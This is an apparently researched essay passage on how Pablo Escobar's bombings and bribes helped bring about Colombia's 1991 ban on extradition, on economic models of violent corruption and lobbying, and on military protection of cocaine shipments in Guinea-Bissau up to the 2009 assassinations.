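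Accepting partial confessions was defensible, because prosecutors often lacked evidence that would stand up in court, and a trafficker convicted of one crime was at least in prison. To make Colombian courts less vulnerable, Gaviria also appointed 82 "faceless" judges, who traveled in armored cars and heard cases from behind one-way glass, with microphones that distorted their voices. In their first two months they convicted 38 of 50 defendants, and the justice minister said none of the judges had received a threat. If domestic trials worked, extradition would matter less. But the concessions came one after another while Escobar held hostages, which gave him good reason to conclude that waiting would bring better terms.

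### The vote of June 19, 1991

In December 1990 Colombians elected a Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution. Its work covered much more than drug trafficking. *The 1991 Constitutional Assembly* (Marulanda, 2004), written by a member of the assembly, describes it as an attempt to end a long history of political exclusion and notes that it was the first such body in which an indigenous Colombian represented his own people. M-19, by then a legal party but still opposed to extradition, held about a quarter of the seats.

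In a secret ballot on June 19, 1991, the assembly voted 51 to 13 to prohibit the extradition of native-born Colombians. Five members abstained and four were absent. Colombians accused of crimes abroad would stand trial at home if Colombian law also punished the offense.

The US ambassador, Thomas McNamara, had said the month before that traffickers' bribes and intimidation had made a free debate impossible. Accusations continued long afterward. Daugherty's *'Bogota government secretary helped Escobar influence 1991 constitution'* reported one on the news site Colombia Reports in 2012. Traffickers probably did try to buy votes, given how they had dealt with judges and politicians for fifteen years, but it is less clear how many they bought. Twenty of the 51 members in the majority would have had to vote the other way for the ban to fail. The secret ballot doesn't settle much either. It protected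 members who wanted to defy Escobar and made it harder for him to check that those he had bribed voted as agreed, but it also hid delegates' votes from the people who had elected them.

Escobar had freed his last two kidnapped journalists on May 20 and announced that he would surrender, but he waited for the assembly to vote on the extradition ban. The ban would outlast the surrender decrees, which protected him only until July 5, when the old constitution was due to expire. A few hours after the vote, a government helicopter took him from a hideout in the jungle to a jail above Envigado, the Medellín suburb where he had grown up. Rafael García Herreros, an 82-year-old priest who had helped negotiate the surrender, went with him to the jail, where Escobar handed the warden a loaded pistol.

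The jail, known as La Catedral, stood on ten acres enclosed by an electric fence. Lessing writes that the government in effect let Escobar build his own prison. His cell measured about 1,000 square feet, ten times the Colombian standard, and overlooked the valley. The authorities of Envigado, where he was popular, controlled the choice of the forty guards inside, and the army and police agreed to stay outside the fence. A Colombian law enforcement official told the Los Angeles Times that the only benefit was having Escobar physically in jail, because he would still be the brains of his organization.

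### Did violence win?

Two weeks later, the cartel announced that it was dismantling its military organization because the assembly had ended extradition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Cartel Renounces Terrorism*. Escobar had fought for a change in the law and stopped the bombings when he got it. *Pennies from heaven* (2018), an article in a United Nations magazine, calls June 19 the day Colombia "knelt down to the narcos". Lessing's judgment is similar but more careful: after Galán's murder, Escobar bet that he could outlast the state and win concessions, and "he seems to have been right", given the terms he received.

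Others doubt that the violence was necessary to end extradition. Many Colombians had objected to extraditing their own citizens as far back as the congressional debate of 1980, before the traffickers had an army, and by 1991 opinion polls showed broad opposition. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk attribute the ban to a combination of domestic forces: nationalism on both left and right, quiet approval of the money the drug trade brought in, and the Extraditables' campaign. The United States did little to discourage the ban. Four months before the new constitution included it, the Bush administration pledged $41 million in anti-narcotics aid, and it had agreed to send evidence for use in Colombian trials. Pardo objects that it is odd to credit violence with ending extradition when violence had repeatedly brought it back. Betancur revived it after Lara's murder, and Barco did so after Galán's.

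Pardo is right that killing prominent politicians backfired each time, at least at first. His point is weaker for the kidnappings, which produced no comparable crackdown and coincided with better and better offers. The bombs also affected public opinion. One of the main reasons people gave pollsters for opposing extradition was that it had caused a surge in terrorism. They also mentioned sovereignty and the life sentences that Colombians were serving in American prisons, but voters who opposed extradition to stop the bombings were giving Escobar what he had bombed for. Bribery doesn't support the argument that the result owed little to criminal power either, because traffickers who bought the votes they needed would still have dictated the policy.

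Even without a ban, extradition might have stopped for a while under the new constitution, because Barco's decrees would have expired and no valid law was left to apply the treaty. Congress could then have passed a new law. The ban took that choice away from Congress and the president unless they amended the constitution, and Escobar had been waiting for this permanence. An assembly that included M-19 might well have voted for some restriction on extradition even in a peaceful country, but violence probably made the ban more absolute and brought it sooner. Violence almost certainly explains the prison, because a peaceful country would have been much less likely to give the most wanted man in its history a suite with a view and let him choose his own guards.

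Escobar won, but with heavy losses. By 1991 his rivals were producing more cocaine than the Medellín cartel, and many of his closest associates were dead. The Colombian government was spending an estimated $2 billion a year on the war. The news magazine *Semana* defended Gaviria's policy as a realistic admission that the state could not capture the big traffickers. Enrique Parejo, a former justice minister who had survived being shot in the face in Budapest, warned that Colombians were deceiving themselves if they thought the traffickers would now help build peace.

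### Escobar's escape and death

Escobar continued to run his business from La Catedral prison for about a year. Gustavo de Greiff, a former attorney general, told Lessing that the government knew this but acted only after Escobar brought a disloyal associate there and murdered him. In July 1992 officials tried to move Escobar to a more secure place, and he escaped easily.

Escobar then tried to repeat the strategy that had worked before. Narco-terrorists assassinated 217 police officers in 1992, according to a count cited by Edmonds-Poli and Shirk. UCDP records that Escobar said in 1993 he would renew the "total war" because police persecution had left him no alternative. Car bombs exploded in Bogotá again, but this time Gaviria offered no comparable settlement. Extradition was already unconstitutional, so Escobar was now fighting mainly for another surrender on comfortable terms. The first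 surrender had humiliated the government, and Gaviria could hardly persuade anyone that a second would hold.

Escobar had also lost the support of other traffickers. In the 1980s they had paid him to fight a shared danger. By 1992 that danger was gone, and Escobar was taxing them and murdering partners he distrusted. Some of his former allies joined the Cali cartel in backing a vigilante group called Los Pepes, short for "people persecuted by Pablo Escobar". Los Pepes killed his lawyers and associates and burned his family's property. Its leaders included the Castaño brothers, who had belonged to MAS. Lessing points out that they were now helping the state against Escobar, just as MAS had once helped it against M-19.

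The government's hunt relied on elite police units Barco had founded after Galán's murder and on extensive American help, including drug enforcement agents and specialists who tracked Escobar's telephone calls. Los Pepes used methods forbidden to the police, and how closely the two worked together remains disputed. Escobar's lawyers and accountants had less protection than he did, and each one who died, fled or changed sides made it harder for him to move money or find a safe house. On December 2, 1993, police traced a call he had made to his son and killed him on a rooftop in Medellín.

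The state defeated Escobar partly with the help of his competitors, who took over much of his business. The Cali cartel gave money to the campaign of Ernesto Samper, who was elected president in 1994, and the Castaño brothers later built the largest paramilitary movement in the country. Coca cultivation rose from 37,500 hectares in 1991 to 67,200 in 1996, and violence reached some of its highest levels in the years after the ban on extradition. But no later trafficker waged that kind of war on the government, so Escobar's death did end the breakdown he had caused.

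### Extradition after 1997

The ban on extradition remained in force for four years after Escobar's death. After evidence emerged that the Cali cartel had paid for part of Samper's campaign, the United States declared Colombia an uncooperative partner in the drug war in 1996 and again in 1997, which cut off most economic aid. Business leaders feared further sanctions. In April 1997 Samper asked Congress to lift the ban, and late that year Congress voted to lift it by a large majority, despite new threats from traffickers.

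In 1991 many Colombians wanted to end extradition because they were tired of violence. By 1997, Edmonds-Poli and Shirk report, Colombians favored extradition because the violence had left them angry and exhausted. They had learned that giving it up didn't bring peace. The amendment was weaker than Washington wanted. It did not apply to earlier crimes, so the Cali leaders could be extradited only if prosecutors could charge them with new ones, and the government could refuse any request.

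Colombia went on to extradite more people to the United States than any other country did, 2,789 from 1997 to March 2023, almost all of them its own citizens. Colombian presidents also used extradition for reasons that had little to do with American pressure. Under a 2005 law, Álvaro Uribe offered armed groups short sentences if they disarmed and confessed, and threatened to extradite those who refused. Criminal groups still retaliate. In 2022, the Clan del Golfo shut down 138 municipalities for four days after the government sent the group's alleged leader to the United States. At least six people died, but the government continued to extradite people afterward.

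Extradition has recently become a bargaining point in peace talks. In February 2025, police arrested Geovany Andrés Rojas, a leader of the Comandos de la Frontera, a cocaine-trafficking group on the border with Ecuador. The Supreme Court approved his extradition that October, but President Gustavo Petro suspended it because he wanted Rojas as a negotiator, according to the Associated Press' *Colombia extradites rebel leader to US as its security strategy aligns* (2026). Petro's conservative successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026, ended the talks and sent Rojas to California in September. By the end of that month, De la Espriella had issued 105 extradition orders, according to El País' *Presidencia anunció nuevas extradiciones y promete aumento en las entregas* (2026). Bombings also continue. In August 2025 a truck bomb outside an air base in Cali killed at least six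 people. *Colombia Vows More Bombings After Truck Bomb* (Petrov, 2026) reports that another killed four in the town of Planadas. On November 23, 2026, a car bomb injured 23 people outside the regional government's offices in Villavicencio. De la Espriella blamed a commander of a faction that descends from the FARC guerrillas, and the city's mayor suspected revenge for military strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Car bomb in central Colombian city injures 23 as violence spreads* (2026). Such groups also attack police stations with drones. They fight mostly over land and trafficking routes that the FARC gave up under its 2016 peace agreement, and none has come close to forcing Colombia to change its constitution.

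## How bribes and threats can tip a state: explanations developed after Colombia

Escobar offered officials money and threatened to kill them in the same message. Until the 2000s, most economists who modeled political influence studied only the money. In their models, interest groups bid for favors with bribes or campaign contributions, and the official chooses among the bids. These models can't explain why Colombian court staff went on strike for bulletproof vests, because an offer an official can refuse never leaves him worse off. Since then, researchers have built models in which criminals can also make threats, and others with a tipping point beyond which criminal power sustains itself.

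### Why threats make bribes cheaper

Dal Bó and colleagues imagine a group that wants a favor from an official, such as a dropped case. Granting it costs the official an amount c, which covers his guilt, the trouble of keeping the secret and the risk of discovery. The group offers a bribe b if he agrees and threatens him with harm p if he refuses. His wage is w either way, so he ends up with w + b − c if he agrees and w − p if he refuses. He agrees when

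b ≥ c − p.

Each unit of threat therefore saves the group a unit of bribe. The model assumes that the first small bribe or threat costs the group almost nothing and that larger ones cost more and more, so an active group will always use some of each.

The model also assumes that some officials can't agree to the deal, because they are incorruptible or because somebody is watching them. The group punishes these officials. It pays for a bribe only when an official agrees and for punishment only when he refuses.

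Suppose c is 10, there is an even chance that the official can be bought, a bribe of b costs the group b² to deliver, and a threat of p costs p² to carry out. With bribes alone, the group must offer the full 10, at a cost of 100, so it will approach the official only if the favor is worth at least 100. If it can also make threats, its cheapest choice is a bribe of 5 and a threat of 5. Half the time it wins the favor and spends 25 on the bribe, and half the time it wins nothing and spends 25 on the punishment, so it breaks even on a favor worth 50. If threats cost a quarter as much to carry out, because gunmen are easy to hire or the police rarely solve murders, the group switches to a bribe of 2 and a threat of 8, and a favor worth 20 is enough.

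| What the group can use | Bribe | Threat | Smallest favor worth pursuing | Ability of the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| Bribes and threats | 5 | 5 | 50 | 4 |
| Threats four times cheaper | 2 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Bribes four times cheaper | 8 | 2 | 20 | 7 |

When violence costs less, smaller groups also turn to corruption. A smuggler who values an official's favor at 30 would leave officials alone in the first two rows of the table but approach them in the third. This is one reason to expect violence and corruption to occur together, although people often think of bribery as the peaceful alternative to murder.

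The last column shows who takes the job. In the model, a person's ability is what he could earn in private business, and the government hires the ablest applicant. The group offers a bribe just large enough to make the official indifferent, so he ends up with w − p whether he agrees or refuses. If the post pays 9, as the table assumes, a threat of 5 reduces its value to 4, and anyone who could earn more elsewhere doesn't apply. Raising the wage would help, but at any given wage the threats drive away the ablest candidates.

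Cheaper bribes help an official whom a group was already threatening, because the group now relies more on money and less on threats. But they also attract new groups, who make threats too. In a model without threats, cheaper bribes would never reduce the quality of officials.

A campaign by the FARC guerrillas shows that a credible threat can work with little violence. In June 2002 they demanded the resignation of 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. The FARC wanted to remove these mayors rather than bribe them, so the episode supports only the part of the theory that says threats drive people out of public office.

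The model probably underestimates how much threats discourage honest people in particular from seeking public office. In the model, the bribe only just compensates a corrupt official, so he ends up no better off than an honest one who refuses and suffers the punishment. Threats therefore give honest people no special reason to stay away. In Colombia, however, the honest official was the one likely to be shot, while someone with few scruples could take the money and feel little of the cost c. Threats should then make public office relatively more attractive to dishonest people. Still, Lara and Galán sought office knowing the danger, and the model cannot represent their motives because it measures ability by private earnings.

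### When weak enforcement reproduces itself

Dal Bó and colleagues then drop the assumption that the cost of making threats is fixed. The cost now depends on how well the state enforces the law, which in turn depends on the ability of the previous period's officials. Able officials enforce the law well, which makes threats expensive, so public office attracts able people. Less able officials have the opposite effect.

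The paper makes this argument with a graph, but the figures in the table also illustrate it. Suppose that ability and enforcement use the same scale and that threats get proportionally cheaper as enforcement weakens. At an enforcement level of 4, groups threaten officials with harm of 5, as in the second row. The post is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, so it attracts officials of ability 4, who keep enforcement at 4. At an enforcement level of 1, threats are four times cheaper, so groups threaten officials with harm of 8 and the post is worth 1. It attracts officials of ability 1, who only just keep enforcement at 1.

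If enforcement slips from 1 to 0.8, the post is worth about 0.67, and the people who take it at that value push enforcement down to 0.67. In the next round enforcement falls to 0.43, and in the round after, the post is worth less than nothing and nobody applies. If enforcement starts at 2 instead, it rises to 2.3, then to 2.7, and keeps climbing toward 4. The level of 1 is an unstable point, so two countries that start just above and just below it may look almost identical and end up very different.

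An unstable point makes temporary measures more valuable. A government just below it needs to push enforcement above 1 only once, and better officials will then continue the improvement, so Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a short crackdown could improve matters permanently. Gaviria's faceless judges fit the same reasoning, because anonymity makes a judge harder to threaten even if he is no braver than his predecessor. Dal Bó and colleagues also make a case for giving officials immunity from prosecution in countries with weak courts. Immunity shelters corrupt officials, but where the courts are bad enough, it mainly protects honest ones from false charges brought by their enemies.

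The paper shows that an unstable point can exist under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't show that Colombia or any other country has one. The point's location depends on how quickly bad officials damage enforcement and how much enforcement deters threats, both of which are hard to measure. Colombia's courts deteriorated badly in the 1980s, but they didn't collapse, and able people continued to serve in them.

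### Why traffickers attack a state they don't want to run

In the bribe-and-threat model, a group that finds an official too expensive can leave him alone and lose nothing. Lessing (2012), in *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying*, points out that a cocaine trafficker doesn't have this option, because the police pursue him whether or not he approaches them. The model therefore can't explain why some traffickers become more violent after a crackdown. Lessing also objects that nobody carries out the threats in the model, but this is not quite right, since the group does punish officials who can't accept the deal.

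Lessing starts by asking what traffickers gain by fighting the state. Rebels often win something. A study he cites by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found that rebels won outright in 24 percent of civil wars fought over the central government. In wars for regional autonomy, they won outright in 17 percent and obtained autonomy in another 23 percent. Traffickers, by contrast, almost never win formal concessions, and when they attack the police, the state usually sends more police.

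Lessing argues that traffickers fight a different kind of war from rebels. In a war of conquest, each side wants to take something the other has, such as a capital city or a province. In a war of constraint, one side uses force to change how the other behaves. Lessing puts civil wars and turf battles between gangs in the first category, and armed international sanctions and wars between traffickers and states in the second. For example, the Extraditables promised in an open letter of December 1986 to stop their attacks as soon as the law prohibited extradition, whereas rebels rarely offer to disband in exchange for one change of policy.

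A trafficker can try to change the law or the way officials enforce it. Violent lobbying pressures presidents, legislators and other leaders to change the law. Violent corruption is aimed at policemen, investigators and trial judges, who can look away from a crime. Its purpose is to make them accept a bribe, and a smaller one than they would otherwise demand. One Colombian prosecutor told Lessing that soon after he was assigned to investigate a Medellín trafficker, a caller offered him money or bullets and said there was plenty of both.

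Traffickers can also pursue either aim quietly, and most do. Lessing's chapter *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017) stresses that nearly every drug organization in the world faces some repression, often severe, but very few attack the state systematically. Most keep a low profile and run away or surrender when the police come.

The Cali cartel preferred bribery. "Why kill judges when you can buy them?" asked one of the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers, who led the cartel. Escobar bought judges too, but found that threats lowered their price. He also used bombings and kidnappings to press national leaders to stop extradition, while the Cali leaders tried to elect a president who would grant them an amnesty, a plan they called the Champagne Project. According to Lessing, they offered large donations to both main presidential candidates in 1994, and only Samper accepted. Samper has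 denied knowing about the money.

One organization can't easily use both approaches, because a trafficker who has blown up an airliner can no longer keep a low profile. Escobar's attacks also endangered the arrangements that Cali had paid for, which gave its leaders a reason to fight him. Lessing adds that they could do so fairly safely, since the state was too busy with Escobar to make them its main target. Cali therefore succeeded in these years partly because of Escobar's violence, as well as its own discretion. The quiet strategy failed too when the campaign donations became public. Samper turned against the cartel, and its leaders went to prison.

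### When traffickers lobby with bombs

Lessing expects violent lobbying only under fairly narrow conditions. Traffickers need a law or policy that leaders might realistically change. In Colombia, extradition remained an open question for about a decade, but no government was likely to legalize cocaine to stop a bombing campaign. Traffickers also have to share the cost, as Colombia's had learned to do through MAS. A policeman who looks away helps only the trafficker who bribed him, so violent corruption can flourish among rivals who would never finance a common campaign. Mexico's cartels were already fighting one another when their war with the state began.

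*Modeling Violent Corruption and Lobbying* (Lessing 2017) treats violent lobbying as a war of attrition, in which each side suffers losses every day it holds out. Violence occurs because neither side knows how much the other can bear. If both knew, the weaker side would give in immediately. Gaviria's successive offers of terms for Escobar's surrender fit this description.

To compare countries, Lessing worked with research organizations in Bogotá, Rio de Janeiro and Mexico City to code newspaper reports of drug-related events. An early version of the data, from 2011, includes 15,076 reports from Colombia for 1986–1993, 6,260 from Brazil for 2007–2009 and 10,340 from Mexico for 2008–2010. In Colombia, bombings made up 12 percent of the reports of violence and kidnappings 11 percent. In Brazil, kidnappings made up 3 percent, and 46 percent of the reports described open clashes, compared with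 4 percent in Colombia. Executions were common in both Mexico (44 percent) and Colombia (54 percent), but bombs were rare in Mexico. Mexican killers also tortured and mutilated victims and left written messages, which Lessing interprets as efforts to build a reputation among many competing groups.

The contrast in bombings and kidnappings fits Lessing's theory, because these are the tactics of people who want to frighten a government. But the figures count reports rather than events, so a widely covered bombing weighs more than a policeman's murder that one newspaper mentioned once. The periods also differ by about two decades. The data don't record motives either, so the large share of executions in Colombia could include killings of rival traffickers, informers and judges who refused bribes. The data are therefore better evidence that lobbying was unusually common in Colombia than that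 violent corruption matters more overall, as Lessing claims.

### How a crackdown can provoke violence

When a government orders a crackdown, honest policemen arrest more traffickers, and corrupt ones can charge more for not arresting them. Lessing cites the boss of Rocinha, Rio's largest *favela* (slum), who said in 2011 that he had regularly paid the police half his gross receipts. A manager in another favela told Lessing that if traffickers paid everything the police demanded, "we'd end up just working for them", and that the alternative to paying was bullets.

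Lessing turned this into a model. A trafficker first decides how much to spend on arms. He then learns what his business will earn, and the police, who don't know the amount, demand a bribe. He can pay, hide or fight. If he hides, he keeps a share h/(h + s) of his earnings, where s is the force the state sends against him and h measures how well hiding works in his business. If he fights, he keeps a share of a/(a + s), where a is his spending on arms.

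Made-up numbers can illustrate how a crackdown changes his choice. Suppose he earns 100 and h is 8. When s is 2, hiding lets him keep 80, so the police can't demand a bribe of more than 20. If he spent 24 on arms, he could keep 92 by fighting, but paying for the arms would leave him with 68, less than he could keep by hiding.

Now the government quadruples s to 8. Hiding saves only 50, and the police can demand the other 50. If the trafficker spends 24 on arms, he could keep 75 by fighting, so the police can't get more than 25 from him. After paying for the arms and the bribe he has 51, slightly more than the 50 he would have without arms, so the crackdown has given him a reason to buy them. Most of the time he will use them only to bargain, but because the police can't see what he earns, they will sometimes demand more than he is willing to pay, and then he will fight.

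The result changes if the government sends the extra force only against traffickers who fight. A trafficker still keeps 80 by hiding but only 51 by arming, so he doesn't arm. Lessing calls this conditional repression. For it to work, the state must use less than its full force against traffickers who don't fight, because a trafficker who already faces full force loses little by shooting at the police. If repression is conditional enough, traffickers in the model never fight. They also pay no bribes, because the police can no longer demand a bribe large enough to justify the risk of taking it.

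The argument assumes that policemen fear traffickers' guns more than they fear punishment for corruption. Where investigators regularly catch corrupt officers, a crackdown should work in the ordinary way. Lessing considers the assumption realistic for all three countries he studies.

His main evidence is the contrast between Mexico and Rio. In December 2006, President Felipe Calderón of Mexico sent the army against all the cartels alike, expecting violence to fall as the cartels broke up. Lessing (2013), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, reports that violence between the cartels and the state increased ninefold in about six years. In late 2008, Rio began to occupy favelas one at a time. The police announced each occupation in advance, gave priority to the most violent areas, and said openly that their aim was to remove armed traffickers, not to end the drug trade. In most cases the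 traffickers left without a fight. Killings by police in Rio de Janeiro state fell from an average of about 1,000 a year in 2002–2008 to 525 in 2011.

The timing supports Lessing's explanation, because both shifts were large and came soon after a change of policy, while poverty and the supply of guns had changed little. But police killings also depend on how readily police shoot, and the new program changed that as well. Lessing cautioned at the time that it was too early to know whether the peace would last. It did not, and by the end of the decade police in the state of Rio were killing more people each year than before the program began. Lessing also chose three places where traffickers had fought the state, and left for later research places such as Bolivia and Peru, where they might have fought but didn't.

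Colombia fits the theory less well. Barco's crackdown in 1989 already distinguished between violent and quiet traffickers, yet Escobar responded with the worst bombings of the war. He may have been willing to endure heavy punishment because he wanted the law changed and thought the government would give in first. The state may also have been using most of its strength against him already, leaving little to add when he killed more people. Lessing finds better support in the years after 1993, when a centralized police force could single out violent groups, and the smaller organizations that succeeded the cartels mostly avoided attacking the state. But these organizations were also much poorer than Escobar, and for four years they had no extradition to fight about.

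Governments find conditional repression hard to adopt. Competing police forces may fail to agree on whom to leave alone, which was a serious problem in Mexico. Politicians who have promised to eradicate drugs also look weak or corrupt if they tolerate some traffickers. Rio had tried a similar program in one group of favelas in the early 2000s, and murders there fell to zero in its first year. The mayor and other rivals of the governor attacked it as a truce with the drug trade, and the government eventually canceled it. In Colombia, several former officials told Lessing that open talks were justified with M-19 but not with Escobar, because guerrillas had fought for social change and traffickers only for money.

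A more serious objection than embarrassment is that punishing only violent traffickers gives the others time to gain control of the state through bribes. The Cali cartel killed fewer officials than Escobar did and came closer than he had to choosing a president. Conditional repression may prevent a war but still allow a breakdown through state capture, unless the government pursues corruption among its own officials just as hard.

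### Why an established organization is hard to break

The bribe-and-threat model and Lessing's model both begin with a criminal group that already exists. van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, ask when people form one and what makes them abandon it. In their model, each person has a fixed role, such as production, distribution or management, and a crime succeeds only if somebody in every role takes part. Each person chooses between crime (s = 1) and honest work (s = 0), and his payoff is

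s × (b × the product of his partners' choices − c).

Here b is the benefit of a successful crime, not a bribe as before, and c is its cost, including the risk of arrest and of losing a shipment. An honest person gets zero. A criminal gets b − c if all his partners are criminals too. If even one partner is honest, the product is zero and the criminal loses c.

With three roles, a criminal needs two partners. If a share x of the people in each role are criminals, the chance that both partners are criminals is x², so crime is worthwhile on average only when x² is greater than c/b, the ratio of its cost to its benefit. When the cost is a quarter of the benefit, more than half the people in each role must already be criminals. When it is 4 percent of the benefit, the threshold falls to one in five. People in the model can also misjudge their prospects, so a few will always make the less rewarding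 choice, whether that is crime or honesty.

If people don't misjudge too often, the ratio of cost to benefit has two thresholds. Above the upper one, crime collapses however common it was. Below the lower one, criminal organizations form even where there were almost none. Between them, either outcome can last, and which one does depends on the community's past. This dependence on the past, called hysteresis in physics, means that undoing a change takes more force than preventing it would have.

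In one example, van Elteren and colleagues find an upper threshold of about 0.56. Suppose a town keeps the ratio at 0.4, between the thresholds, and has little crime. The police then neglect their work for some years, the ratio falls below the lower threshold, and a criminal organization forms. When the town restores its old policing and the ratio returns to 0.4, the organization survives, because its members can now find partners easily and are no longer deterred by a risk that would once have stopped them. The town has to raise the ratio above 0.56 to break the organization up. After that, it can return to 0.4 without crime coming back.

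The police can also succeed without changing the costs, by removing enough criminals at once to bring the number below the critical share. The remaining members then can't find partners and give up. If the number stays above that share, recruits replace the losses. Removing people with rare skills is especially effective, because in the model an organization is weaker when its members know few people in the roles they lack. The killing of Escobar's lawyers and accountants weakened him in a similar way, though the model doesn't cover whether such methods are acceptable.

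van Elteren and colleagues didn't fit the model to any country and leave comparison with real data to later work. The threshold of 0.56 belongs to one set of assumptions, and nobody could use it to judge how close Colombia was to anything. Criminals in the model have no boss, bribe nobody and never shoot at the police. The model also predicts how many people take part in crime, which is different from how much power they have over the government, as Colombia found after Escobar's death.

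The model's omission of violence matters most if a government wants to act on it. To get above the upper threshold, the government would have to put much more pressure on all criminals at once, and it would achieve very little if it stopped short. But Lessing expects such an increase to make criminals buy guns where the police are corrupt. A government with corrupt police might therefore face a more violent organization before it had applied enough pressure to break it up.

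## Guinea-Bissau, 1998 to 2026: soldiers and politicians take over the protection of cocaine

Escobar had to frighten or bribe the officials of a state that was hunting him. In Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony of about two million people on the West African coast, traffickers paid army officers and politicians to guard their cocaine. This form of state capture has lasted two decades, though many of the people who began it have died. The evidence for the cocaine trade is much stronger than the evidence that it caused any particular coup, despite the country's reputation for coups fought over cocaine.

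### An unpaid army and an unguarded coast

Guinea-Bissau's army began as the guerrilla force that won independence from Portugal in 1974. *Cocaine Politics in Guinea-Bissau* contrasts it with the armies that many neighboring countries inherited from colonial rule. Its origins therefore don't fit Tilly's idea that new states received their overly powerful armies from abroad, although the army came to dominate politics much as he described. GI-TOC puts the army's size at two soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, well above the ratio in neighboring countries. Governments struggled to pay the troops, and in October 2004 soldiers revolting over pay killed the chief of staff.

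Smuggling had split the country's leaders before cocaine became important. In the 1990s senior officials raised money by selling weapons to separatists in Casamance, the part of Senegal just across the border. When the sales became public in 1998, President João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira dismissed the army chief, Ansumane Mané, although it later emerged that Vieira was deeply involved himself. Mané turned the army against Vieira. Troops from Senegal and Guinea fought for Vieira in the civil war, which lasted eleven months and ended when he fled to Portugal. For years, officers remembered which of them had fought for him and which had fought against him.

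The winners had little to share from the legal economy. Cashew nuts are the main export, so one bad harvest or a fall in the price hurts the whole country. GI-TOC reports that taxes have long amounted to only about a tenth of national income. Much of the coast is unguarded. Most of the dozens of islands in the Bijagós archipelago are uninhabited, and the navy had no ships to patrol them. In those years the Judicial Police never had more than about fifteen officers to investigate organized crime, and they seldom had money for fuel. The country also had no proper prison.

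In 2006 the Judicial Police seized a single shipment of 674 kilograms of cocaine worth an estimated $39 million, roughly as much as the government collected in taxes in a year. Estimates of the country's total output that year range from about $300 million to $600 million, so taxes at a tenth of output would have been $30 million to $60 million. Foreign aid made the actual budget larger.

Most of that value never reached Bissau, because cocaine costs far more in Europe than in West Africa. Senior officers reportedly took 13 to 15 percent, and 13 percent of 674 kilograms is about 88 kilograms. At €14,000 a kilogram, a price that two men from Guinea-Bissau later agreed to pay in Colombia, the officers' share would have been worth about €1.2 million. That would have paid a thousand soldiers for fifteen months at the 2022 minimum wage of about €80 a month. It would not have rescued the treasury,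 but it mattered a great deal to a general who needed armed men to stay loyal.

### How the protection worked

The Colombians needed introductions to set up this business. A few local businessmen who had lived in Spain or Portugal could provide them, because they knew drug dealers there and politicians at home. Vieira, in exile, needed money for a comeback. People in Bissau who followed the trade say that one of these businessmen connected him with Colombian traffickers, but no court has tested the claim. GI-TOC finds that large amounts of cocaine were already passing through the country by early 2005, some months before Vieira won back the presidency, so he did not create the trade alone. Within a year of his election, three Latin American groups were operating in Guinea-Bissau, and each was paying the military.

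Small planes brought the cocaine to hidden airstrips at first and later, as the protectors grew bolder, to the international airport. Ships also brought it, transferring it offshore to smaller boats that landed in the Bijagós or at other unwatched points along the coast. Soldiers unloaded the drugs, escorted the convoys and guarded the stores. Cocaine keeps well, so traffickers could leave large quantities in the country and divide them up as buyers appeared. Trucks took the biggest loads north through Senegal or Mali to Mauritania. Smaller dealers bought part of the stock and sent it along the same roads, and couriers carried still smaller amounts to Europe on passenger flights.

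Traffickers paid officers who could let a plane land and politicians who could get a suspect released. Very little of the money reached people below them. According to GI-TOC, this is because moving cocaine through Guinea-Bissau takes few workers and no popular support, whereas illegal loggers there have to bribe community leaders before cutting down trees. Ordinary people see political money mainly at election time, as small cash payments, T-shirts and mobile phones. GI-TOC also stresses that the state could be useless at providing public services and still very good at protecting smugglers. Nobody outside the state had enough force to offer traffickers rival protection, which helps explain why the trade caused so little street violence.

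The officials who protected traffickers in Guinea-Bissau could also threaten them, a possibility the bribe-and-threat model leaves out. The officials had more guns than the traffickers, and soldiers eventually began to steal the cocaine they were supposed to guard.

### Seizures that came to nothing

In late 2005 fishermen near the village of Quinhamel pulled packets of white powder out of the sea. They didn't know what it was and tried it as seasoning and fertilizer. Some fishermen painted buildings with cocaine that washed ashore in these years. Three men then flew in and tried to buy the powder back, escorted by soldiers. The Judicial Police arrested them and seized €700,000, but the men went free a few days later, apparently because the presidency had intervened.

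The 674 kilograms of cocaine seized in 2006 went into a safe at the finance ministry. A treasury official told a UN news agency that soldiers had arrived and demanded to count the drugs, "and we never saw them again". The government later said it had destroyed the drugs but offered no proof.

In August 2007 the Judicial Police raided a warehouse in Bissau and arrested two Colombians. A whiteboard in the office showed a map of the country's leadership, including members of parliament, the army chief and the president of the Supreme Court, with what looked like a rough record of payments. In one corner, four stick figures joined by arrows appeared to represent President Vieira, the army chief Batista Tagme Na Waie, the defense minister Hélder Proença and the interior minister Baciro Dabó. The public prosecutor ordered the Colombians released on bail, which was paid with €95,000 that the police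 had seized during the raid. The police refused to let the men go until the government insisted, and both then left the country immediately.

The whiteboard is unusually good evidence because the traffickers apparently made it for their own use and had no reason to mislead a court. It lists the people they thought they needed, and perhaps those they believed they were paying. It can't prove that everyone listed took money, since an intermediary could have kept a bribe meant for a minister.

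In July 2008 soldiers stopped police and customs officers from inspecting an executive jet at Bissau airport, and allegedly unloaded about 500 kilograms of cocaine from it. The jet then broke down and was still parked there six years later. The justice minister, Carmelita Pires, and the attorney general received death threats over the investigation.

Police in Guinea-Bissau repeatedly found the drugs or the traffickers, and soldiers or senior officials then intervened. Deliberate protection explains this much better than incompetence does, because a weak police force would have missed most of these shipments. However, no court ever established who gave the orders.

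### The killings of 2009, the mutiny and the 2012 coup

GI-TOC believes that the trade peaked around 2007 and then shrank quickly because soldiers' thefts had driven the Colombians to neighboring countries. Officers and politicians now had less money to divide, and many already distrusted one another. Na Waie had fought against Vieira in the civil war and later reportedly helped him return to power.

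In January 2009 soldiers assigned to the presidential palace fired on Na Waie's car. On March 1 a bomb under a staircase at army headquarters killed him. Within hours, soldiers loyal to Na Waie attacked President Vieira's house, beat him badly and killed him. In June gunmen killed the last two of the four men from the corner of the whiteboard, Proença and Dabó, who was about to begin his presidential campaign.

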